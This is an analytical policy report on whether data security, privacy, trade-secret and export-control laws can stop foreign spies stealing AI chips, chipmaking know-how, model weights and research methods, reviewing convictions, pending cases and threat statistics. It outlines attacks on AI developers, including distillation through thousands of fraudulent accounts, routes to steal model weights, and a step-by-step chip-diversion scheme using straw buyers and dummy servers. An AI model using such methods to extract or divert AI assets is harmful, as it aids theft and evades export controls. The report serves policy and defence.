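# Can data security and privacy law stop foreign intelligence services from stealing AI chips and models?

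## What can be stolen, and what the proposed laws would do

Advanced artificial intelligence depends on two expensive products, specialised chips and the models that companies train by running thousands of those chips for weeks or months. American firms lead in designing both, and foreign intelligence services, above all China's, are accused of stealing them. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a December 2026 New York Times investigation, which found that spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. The investigation also named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors alongside China. On China's motives, the Georgetown University analyst William Hannas told Winton and Jarvie, in *China's spy network in the Golden State*, that Beijing wants to develop its own technology faster, depend less on foreign suppliers and lead in fields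 such as AI.

Proposed data security and privacy laws would require companies to protect what they hold, stop them from passing certain data to hostile countries and give people more say over data about themselves. The laws would also impose criminal penalties and sanctions on those who steal. Whether they could prevent theft depends a good deal on what the thief is after.

### Five things a rival can take

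Chip designs and manufacturing know-how are partly files and partly experience. A design is a set of computer files that lays out a chip's circuits. Know-how includes process recipes and machine settings, but also what engineers have learned about which of the many production steps tend to go wrong. Thieves can copy the files over a network, but much of the experience leaves a company only when an engineer does. A country that can make good chips has no need to buy or smuggle them, and Chinese firms are already spending money towards that goal. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese-made chips, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Taiwanese reporter 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. A stolen design is not enough by itself, because somebody still has to manufacture the chip.

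AI chips are physical goods, and those who obtain them illegally usually pay for them. The usual offence is chip diversion, which means moving lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country that export rules forbid. Black-market prices are a fairly direct measure of what the chips are worth. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times what it costs in the United States. Chips can't be copied as files can, so each diverted chip adds only a fixed amount of computing power.

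Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. They are stored as files, which the research institute RAND (2024) put at terabytes for leading models. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch AI data in which the most expensive training runs have grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the structure the numbers fit into. RAND estimated the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The stolen copy also runs without the owner's monitoring or restrictions. *China's Illicit Campaign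 to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to Congress from a think tank close to President Trump, cites a 2023 remark by Anthropic's chief information security officer that protecting "that one file" took up almost half of the job.

Research and engineering secrets are the methods behind the models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among them new ways to train a model, techniques for improving it after training, and ways to run it more cheaply. A single method may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a thief can target the least protected copy. Some of the most valuable methods are also very compact. Experts at the study's workshop pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, is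 compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

The value of such methods is easiest to see in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A rival who obtained a full year's worth of these methods, and could use them all, would gain about as much as from tripling its stock of chips. AI companies' spending also suggests that the methods are valuable. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. Most of the money went toward finding out what works, and a competitor who learns the results can skip much of that research. Spending has grown since then. Anthropic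 spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, for research and all other uses, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The method may well be more valuable to a state with a strong AI industry, while the weights are almost certainly more valuable to a state without one.

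Finally, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, through a technique called distillation. The rival sends the model a great many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. These answers are ordinary text, which the developer's servers send to anyone with an account. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, so the technique itself is not an offence. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese firms and describe "significantly shorter" development times and lower training costs for firms that distil, but quantify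 neither. Mahmood, who regards distillation as a foundation of Chinese AI, concedes that its effect on the pace of Chinese progress is hard to estimate.

### The routes in

Hacking is the most familiar route. RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine groups, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority of them. They range from stolen passwords and outdated software to tampering with a supplier's products and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

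None of this is necessary for an insider, which means anyone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, who takes or passes on protected information. The best-known example is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury convicted in January 2026 over the theft of more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets. Mahmood points out that insiders and hackers can also work together, since an employee can tell intruders where to look and help cover their tracks.

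An outside intelligence service can recruit an insider by bribing or blackmailing someone already on the staff, or by coaching its own candidate through a job application. A rival firm can also hire away an engineer, who brings whatever they remember. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such methods as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. They also noted the risk that staff whom nobody has recruited will say too much at a conference or a party.

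Front companies hide the real customer. 方 describes brokers in the chip trade who buy servers lawfully in other countries and reroute them to China. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) investigates businesses that resell access to American models to users in China. A front company can also invest in a firm, become its supplier or buy its data.

Distillation relies on sending a model huge numbers of questions, spread over many accounts so that no single account stands out. Customers' questions pass through grey-market relays, which the NSA, CISA and FBI call "transfer stations", and these conceal where the questions come from.

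### The kinds of law

The proposals draw on five kinds of law, which differ in whom they bind and what they protect.

| Kind of law | Whom it binds | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Security duties | Whoever holds the data or models | The data or models that the duty names, up to a set standard |
| Data-transfer bans | Companies and people who might sell or share the data | Certain data, against access by certain countries or persons |
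| Privacy law | Organisations that collect, use or sell personal data | Individuals' control over data about themselves |
| Trade-secret and espionage law | Anyone who steals, passes on or knowingly receives a secret | Valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret |
| Export controls | Sellers, exporters and resellers | Chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology, against forbidden buyers and uses |

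Privacy law and data-transfer bans are often confused because both concern personal data, but *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) distinguishes them by purpose. Privacy law gives people the right to know what a company collects about them, to refuse its sale, and to demand its deletion. A transfer ban protects the country, and it applies regardless of what the people in the dataset have agreed to. Licata helped run the main American example, the Justice Department's Data Security Program, and writes as its advocate. The rule behind that program, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), defines sensitive personal data to include categories such as precise location, health, financial, and biometric data. The definition excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets.

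Licata notes that health and financial records help a foreign service coerce and recruit people. A law that keeps such records from foreign services might therefore make the engineers who work on chips and models harder to find and pressure.

Trade-secret law covers the technology itself. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) includes designs, processes, methods and computer code, however they are stored. The information must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company that neglects its own security may therefore lose the law's protection.

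Two federal crimes use this definition. For ordinary theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the owner would suffer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) section, they must show instead that the thief intended or knew that the act would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The maximum prison term is ten years for ordinary theft and fifteen for economic espionage. Both laws apply to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if an act to further the crime took place in the United States, according to the statute's text as published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

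Export controls protect the government's interest in who gets the goods, even when the seller is willing, whereas trade-secret law protects the owner's interest in keeping a secret. Export controls can also cover more than the transfer of goods. In November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in data centres outside China.

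### The argument for prevention by law

Nobody in this debate has set out the full argument in one place, but it seems to need four premises.

1. The losses run through things or routes that the law covers. A statute on personal data, for instance, has to have some bearing on how designs, chips or weights get away.
2. The law binds someone who could stop them. That might be the developer who stores the weights, the data broker (a company that collects or buys personal data and sells it) or the chip reseller. It might also be the thief, if a court can reach the thief.
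3. Those whom the law binds can reach a standard that stops an intelligence service. Keeping out ordinary criminals is a lower bar, which is why RAND ranks protection of model weights in five security levels, according to the attacker each should stop.
4. Where protection fails, penalties change the thief's calculation. Prison terms, fines and sanctions would have to make the likely cost of stealing exceed the gain.

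The third premise relies on deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed or too difficult to be worth attempting. The fourth relies on deterrence by punishment, and a law might achieve one kind of deterrence without the other.

How strong the premises need to be depends on what "prevent" means. It can mean stopping theft altogether or, more loosely, making it rarer, slower and more expensive. The strict sense is very hard to satisfy against an opponent who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, a thief who makes ten attempts with a 10% chance each has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Better security that cuts the chance per attempt to 2% reduces the overall chance to about 18%, which makes theft much less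 likely but doesn't rule it out.

Which of the two senses matters more also depends on the asset. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and the owner cannot recall it, so for weights a developer wants something close to the strict sense. With chips, quantity matters, and a law that halved the number of smuggled servers would roughly halve the computing power they supply. For research secrets, delaying a theft may be worth nearly as much as preventing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some methods give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds them independently, while others stay valuable for years. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Mahmood, so even a few months' delay would be a substantial part of the lead.

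## What is known about foreign spying on AI developers and chip makers

The public evidence of foreign spying on AI companies ranges from jury verdicts to rough guesses, and news coverage often mixes them. Convictions are the strongest evidence, because the defence has had a chance to challenge the case. A criminal charge shows only that prosecutors think they can prove something. Governments' public statements usually leave out the intelligence behind them, and nobody can ask anonymous officials to defend what they said. Security companies base their estimates on what their own products detect, and they sell protection against the threat they are estimating.

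Insiders have taken valuable chip and AI secrets, and Chinese companies have benefited in some cases. It is much harder to show that an intelligence service directed those insiders. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model.

### What courts have established

The strongest American case is the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The jury found him guilty of economic espionage as well as trade-secret theft, so it accepted that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to IANS.

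A jury has also convicted an insider at an American technology company who worked for a Gulf government, although the case was not about AI. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, Abouammo and a colleague, Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including dissidents and critics of the government. The jury found Abouammo guilty in August 2022. The Saudi officials wanted personal data, which privacy law protects.

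For chip manufacturing, the best-documented cases come from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where some of the leading manufacturers and toolmakers are based.

| Technology | Who received it | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2-nanometre process (Taiwan) | An employee of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker | National Security Act, Trade Secrets Act | Charges in August 2025; prosecutors sought 14, nine and seven years |
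| Samsung's 18-nanometre memory process (South Korea) | CXMT, a Chinese memory maker | Industrial technology protection law | Seven years for the main defendant at first instance, February 2025 |
| Samsung's 10-nanometre-class memory process (South Korea) | CXMT | Industrial technology protection law | Ten people charged in December 2025 |
| Confidential information from ASML and NXP (Netherlands) | A person in Russia | Sanctions law | Three years, July 2025 |

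TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its newest generation of manufacturing is called 2-nanometre. The main defendant, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Prosecutors said he asked former colleagues still at TSMC for confidential material to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines, so that TSMC would choose them for its 2-nanometre production lines. Prosecutors later charged the subsidiary too, for doing too little to prevent the theft. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and had found no sign of the information reaching third parties.

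Taiwan strengthened its National Security Act in 2022, largely out of concern about China. But one of the first big cases under the new provisions involved a supplier from a friendly country, whose employee was apparently trying to win business from the victim. Prosecutors did not allege that any government had directed the employee.

The South Korean cases fit the usual picture of Chinese technology theft better. Both concern DRAM, the working memory of computers. AI processors rely on stacks of DRAM, so a country that wants to make its own AI chips needs good DRAM too. In the earlier case, a former Samsung manager, whom the court identified only by the surname Kim, went to work for CXMT and took Samsung's process information with him. In the later case, prosecutors said that an engineer had copied several hundred production steps by hand before leaving, which software that watches for large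 downloads would not have detected. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won, or more than $1 billion, developing that process.

CXMT began with money from a Chinese local government, so the state had an interest in its success, but this doesn't show that a state agency ordered the theft. The Korean prosecutors didn't need to show that, because Korean law punishes the transfer of protected technology abroad no matter who receives it.

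In the Dutch case, the court convicted a Russian engineer who had worked at the chip maker NXP and at ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The charge was based on European sanctions, which forbid giving Russia this kind of technical help, so again prosecutors could win without identifying a spy agency. ASML has also had losses connected with China, but these are less well documented in court. In February 2023, the company said that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It did not publicly name a recipient, and said it didn't think the loss was material to its business.

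In 2019 a California court awarded ASML $845 million against XTAL, a company founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, over stolen software. After a Dutch newspaper reported links between XTAL and the Chinese government, ASML's chief executive rejected the idea that the company had been the victim of a national conspiracy. ASML knew the facts better than outsiders did, but it also had a large business in China to protect.

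Nearly everyone in these cases had worked for the victim or got the material from an employee. This supports the claim that insiders are a major route for stealing know-how. The cases probably overstate insiders' share of the theft, though, because employees are easier to investigate than hackers abroad, who may leave no evidence that a court could use.

### Two open cases in Silicon Valley

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that executives used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and business opportunities. Such a device could record research ideas that are worth stealing and short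 enough to say aloud.

The physical evidence is fairly detailed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which paraphrases the Justice Department's press release, gives the alleged sequence:

- On about September 28 someone plugged the recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, into the back of a television. OpenAI staff found it two days later, with its contents encrypted.
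- On October 5 Alfozan entered the room, which he had no authority to use, and appeared to look behind the television.
- The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room. They found his wallet, his identity card and a second recorder much like the first.

Prosecutors also say he used a chatbot account in his wife's name to research how to build a recorder with live listening and encrypted storage. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports their claims that he also uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential documents.

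The evidence about whom he was working for, if anyone, is much weaker. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government had booked him a one-way flight to Riyadh for October 12, three days after his arrest, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The same article reports that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

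These facts bear mainly on whether he would flee. A government would presumably pay to bring home a citizen it had sent to spy, but it might well do the same for any citizen in trouble. Judge Alex Tse seems to have drawn a similar distinction between flight risk and spying. He first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but released him on a $1 million bond on November 24, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

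Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government or stealing trade secrets, and his lawyer says they have acknowledged finding no new evidence of either. To convict him, they need to prove only that he illegally recorded conversations or tried to, not that the conversations contained valuable secrets or that Saudi Arabia stood to benefit. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years, compared with fifteen for economic espionage.

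Prosecutors say the case may grow. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), relaying CNBC, quotes their complaint that the defence "appears to presume, without support," that the investigation is over. According to IANS, they told the court they were still investigating what the defendant meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer. They have also asked the court to return him to custody, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes, and a hearing is set for December 3. So far, the case provides decent evidence that somebody bugged OpenAI, but very little that a state was responsible.

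Unlike the charges against Alfozan, those against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, include acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. Prosecutors will have to prove this. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026), an opinion article that draws on Justice Department and FBI accounts, names the alleged target as Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the military. According to the FBI, the Russian government recruited, directed and paid D'iu to gather information about Palantir's staff.

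His alleged methods were mostly old-fashioned. He followed employees to their homes, in one case for nearly 30 miles, and tried to photograph their screens in coffee shops. His handlers also told him to leave his laptop at chosen spots near the company so they could operate it remotely and collect information from people nearby. The FBI found a notebook with ten employees' handwritten addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses. Durns does not report that D'iu obtained any of Palantir's technology. If the charges are true, he was still working out which employees might be worth approaching or pressuring.

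According to the newsletter Spies, Lies & Cybercrime, American prosecutors have charged three people who worked at Google and other technology companies with taking more than 300 files, including secrets about processor security. Some of the material allegedly ended up in Iran.

### The allegation about Alice Huang

The most prominent spying allegation of 2026 concerns Alice Huang, who once ran Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The allegation has not led to a criminal charge against her. She had a close personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, so an intelligence service would have valued that access highly.

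American intelligence officials have concluded that Alice Huang was an asset of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, according to Tatlow's *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*. An asset is someone an intelligence service uses, whether or not they are on its staff. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) relays a CNN report that American agencies are divided over whether she was a formal operative or a private citizen co-opted by the state.

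The most specific public claim is that Alice Huang was in touch with a ministry officer from early 2025 to mid-2026, according to American intelligence reports described by The New York Times. Articles such as *Alice Huang was in touch with Chinese spy agency while romancing Jensen* (2026) spread that account more widely. Megaspeed says she left the company more than a year before mid-November 2026 (Viviani, 2026, *Megaspeed*). If both accounts are right, at least some of the contact took place after she left.

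Contact with an intelligence officer is suspicious, but it doesn't show what she told the officer or whether she had much choice about talking. In November, three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. Their wording relies on press reports, so it adds little independent confirmation.

China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) cites a source who says the alleged spy lives in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials. If so, an American court is unlikely to test the allegation soon, because it would first need to have her in custody.

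Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in a December 3 statement to the Senate Banking Committee that he had never given sensitive or confidential information to the Chinese woman accused of passing information, and that he had not believed she was a spy (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia had already said that customers such as Megaspeed received only ordinary business information (*Chinese woman close to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang accused of passing information*, 2026).

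The people making these denials have a lot to lose, and Huang's memory may be unreliable. Two days earlier, he had spent nearly 12 hours before House investigators, largely answering "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. Ma (2026) reports in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* that Nvidia's board had heard from senior levels of the American government before it reinstated him. The board said that his return "poses no national security risk", but the investigations continue.

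If the officials are right about Alice Huang, China had an agent close to the head of the world's most important chip designer. That would be serious whatever she obtained, but nobody has publicly identified a design or any other trade secret that she passed on. The more concrete suspicion is that Megaspeed helped move physical chips into China.

Jensen Huang says the American government never gave him a defensive briefing about her, meaning a private warning that a person might be working for a foreign service. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026) cites reporting in The New York Times that President Trump kept information about her to himself for a year, for fear of damaging Nvidia. If both accounts are accurate, the government knew of the danger but did not warn Huang, who was best placed to act on it, and a law that binds companies would not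 have fixed that.

Complaints of this kind are not limited to Nvidia. Military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives find the help one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*).

### What companies and governments report

Most approaches to employees never lead to a criminal charge. A New York Times investigation in December 2026 tried to uncover such cases. It drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, with sources including company staff, security specialists and former law enforcement officials, according to IANS.

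The most vivid account in the Times comes from an engineer in Google's AI division. A woman approached him at a gym in New York and claimed to come from a small California town near his hometown. She later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team. He later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the Times, though that person could presumably confirm what happened more easily than who had sent her. If she was a spy, she may have researched his hometown before meeting him.

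A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, meaning romantic or sexual approaches on behalf of a spy agency, had nearly doubled over the past year. This is one person's estimate at one company, with no starting number, so the increase could be from about five cases to ten or from about 200 to 400. Part of it may also come from better reporting, though it's hard to say how much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff advice about such approaches during 2026, and employees who have just been warned will report encounters they would once have ignored.

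Ynet's *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* summarises an investigation by The Times of London in which American experts described Chinese and Russian agents posing as investors, researchers and romantic partners. One of the experts, James Mulvenon of the consultancy Pamir Consulting, said he had been a target himself. According to the article, agents also used start-up contests and LinkedIn to find people.

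Besides China, The New York Times named Russia, the Saudi government and corporate rivals as culprits, and the evidence against them is uneven. The charges in a pending prosecution allege direction by the Russian state. Saudi spying has been proven at Twitter but is only suspected at OpenAI. The Taiwanese case against Tokyo Electron's subsidiary and the XTAL judgment suggest that ordinary commercial motives can account for serious thefts. Dorfman and Cadell add American allies, naming France and Israel, and describe their spying in Silicon Valley as an open secret.

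The public record is probably incomplete, because the usual counts leave out thefts that nobody announces. Former FBI officials have said that companies and the government sometimes played down or suppressed suspected espionage cases because publicity might hurt the companies' business.

Governments occasionally make detailed accusations. In September 2026 Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said that a China-linked research institution had funded academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the results to Chinese intelligence. According to The Korea Daily, MI5 suggested that more than 100 researchers might have helped without knowing it. An on-the-record statement by a security service deserves more weight than an anonymous briefing, though MI5 did not have to prove its claim in court. The word "theft" does not fit the case well, since the researchers willingly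 gave their findings to what they thought was an ordinary funder.

### What the numbers measure

The Washington Times (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted cyberattacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike's report appeared on June 9, 2026 and covers roughly the preceding year, according to TechNews' *美研調：AI 熱潮下，科技業最大資安威脅來自中國相關駭客* (2026), which relays Reuters.

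This figure is a share of the state-sponsored attacks that CrowdStrike saw and attributed, so it doesn't show whether the number of Chinese attacks rose. If Russian hackers lost interest in technology companies, the Chinese share would rise even if the number of Chinese attacks stayed the same. The figure also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded, or how many were after AI, since technology companies hold other things worth stealing. It leaves out attacks that CrowdStrike never noticed, which could matter a good deal if the best hackers are also the hardest to detect.

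CrowdStrike's account of motive also involves some inference. The company says that China-linked groups steal AI capabilities that they "cannot build fast enough on their own". According to TechNews, it argues that a campaign of this size fits the Chinese government's strategic priorities. That is reasonable, but the campaign could also fit those priorities if some hackers were working on their own initiative and hoping to sell what they found.

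CrowdStrike also reports that a Chinese group it calls Murky Panda "impacted" more than 340 American organisations with password spraying, in which hackers try one common password on many accounts. That figure may include organisations whose accounts the group never got into. More worrying is CrowdStrike's separate account of China-linked hackers who kept long-term access to North American technology companies.

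The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at companies that do classified work. It identified about 2,900 incidents of foreigners seeking sensitive information or technology in fiscal year 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report, according to IANS. Over the same period, suspicious contacts reported to the agency fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000.

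Confirmed incidents rose by about 7% while the reports behind them fell by about 30%. The agency may have become better at picking out real cases, companies may have stopped sending in trivial reports, or foreign collectors may have become easier to spot. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which. They also cover defence contractors and universities with security clearances, so they leave out many AI developers and include many firms unrelated to AI. And they count all attempts to get information, whether or not they succeeded.

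A third count, by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is much smaller. It recorded 224 incidents of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) cites this figure in questioning America's own policy against spying for commercial advantage. That is fewer than ten incidents a year, compared with the defence agency's 2,900. The two figures are compatible because the think tank counts Chinese cases that became public, while the agency counts approaches from any country that companies reported in private. Quoting only one of them can make the problem look rare or overwhelming.

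Two figures in a Korea Daily article are weaker still. The first is a European agency's estimate that China's intelligence and security services employ about 600,000 people. That total includes the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's ordinary police, so it is a poor measure of how many people are after foreign technology. The second concerns Chinese state-backed hackers. The FBI's director said in 2024 that they outnumbered the FBI's own cyber staff by at least 50 to one, but the article attributes to the FBI an estimate that they outnumber the entire American cybersecurity workforce by that ratio, which would mean tens of millions of hackers.

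### Whether a state has stolen a leading model's weights

No government, court or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. In the known cases, Ding took documents about Google's AI infrastructure, the charge against Alfozan concerns recorded conversations, and the White House's April 2026 accusation against China concerned distillation.

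The closest known intrusion at a leading developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported more than a year later that a hacker had gotten into the company's internal messaging system and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the public or the FBI.

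Model weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither leak involved a known spy. Both models were less capable than the best of their day, and their developers had already let outsiders hold copies. The leaks show that once several parties hold copies of a model's weights, the owner's control over them depends on the least careful party.

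The lack of a confirmed theft is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would come to light, and it might not. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A company that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency that learned of the theft by spying on the thief would not want to reveal how it knew. The thief could also run the stolen model in private, where nobody outside could compare it with the original.

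The best evidence against theft of the latest American models is how much trouble Chinese companies have taken to copy American models by other means. Anthropic accused three of them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. A company with the weights of the newest Claude model would have little need for these accounts, because it could generate as many answers as it liked on its own computers. This makes it less likely that Chinese AI companies have been working with stolen copies of the latest American models. It's weaker evidence about the Chinese state, since an intelligence service that had the weights might use them for its own purposes, such as hacking, and never share them with a company.

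## Smuggled chips and models copied through their answers

Chinese companies have obtained large numbers of restricted American chips and copied some of the abilities of American models, mostly without breaking in. Buyers paid for the chips, often at a significant premium. Rivals trained their models on answers that American developers' servers had sent to customers who hid their identities. These may be the two largest documented losses, so it matters whether either counts as theft and whether data law would apply to it.

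### How restricted chips reach China

Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, from the United States to China. Smugglers get around this by hiding the destination. The details vary, but in prosecutors' accounts a typical scheme goes like this:

1. A broker finds a customer in China and recruits a straw buyer, meaning a company that orders in its own name on someone else's behalf.
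2. The straw buyer tells the seller that it will use the servers itself, or gives false papers that name some other harmless end user.
3. The seller ships the goods to a country where that story is plausible.
4. A logistics company repackages the servers and sends them on to China. Export law calls this second shipment a re-export and requires a licence for it too.
5. If inspectors ask to see the servers, somebody has to show them something.

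A Chinese customer can also leave the chips in the third country and use them over the internet, which makes the last two steps unnecessary.

Nvidia's way of selling helps smugglers because the company often doesn't deal directly with the final user. It sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains.

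Operation Gatekeeper, which American authorities announced in December 2025, uncovered a chip-smuggling scheme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty.

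Prosecutors charged two more men in the same operation. They allege that people working for one of the men removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses and replaced them with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, well under half of the $160 million.

The Super Micro case is larger and more elaborate. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, along with its Taiwan manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The charges, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, concern a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers during 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of those servers went to China over about three weeks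 in spring 2025, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

Prosecutors say the group fooled Super Micro's own auditors with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. Before a visit from the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, and a surveillance camera recorded them. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October, while Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

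Sellers' checks sometimes work. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, using invented customers in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. When one of the men drafted a pitch for new partners, another allegedly told him "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." In the Super Micro case, by contrast, the compliance team had to contend with one of the company's founders.

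### Megaspeed's purchases

Press reports commonly estimate that Megaspeed, a Singapore company once run by Alice Huang, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Tom's Hardware traces the company to a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state, and says Megaspeed quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to use. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so would chips in storage or in undisclosed data centres. Only an inspection could determine which explanation is right, but announced inspections can be unreliable, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show.

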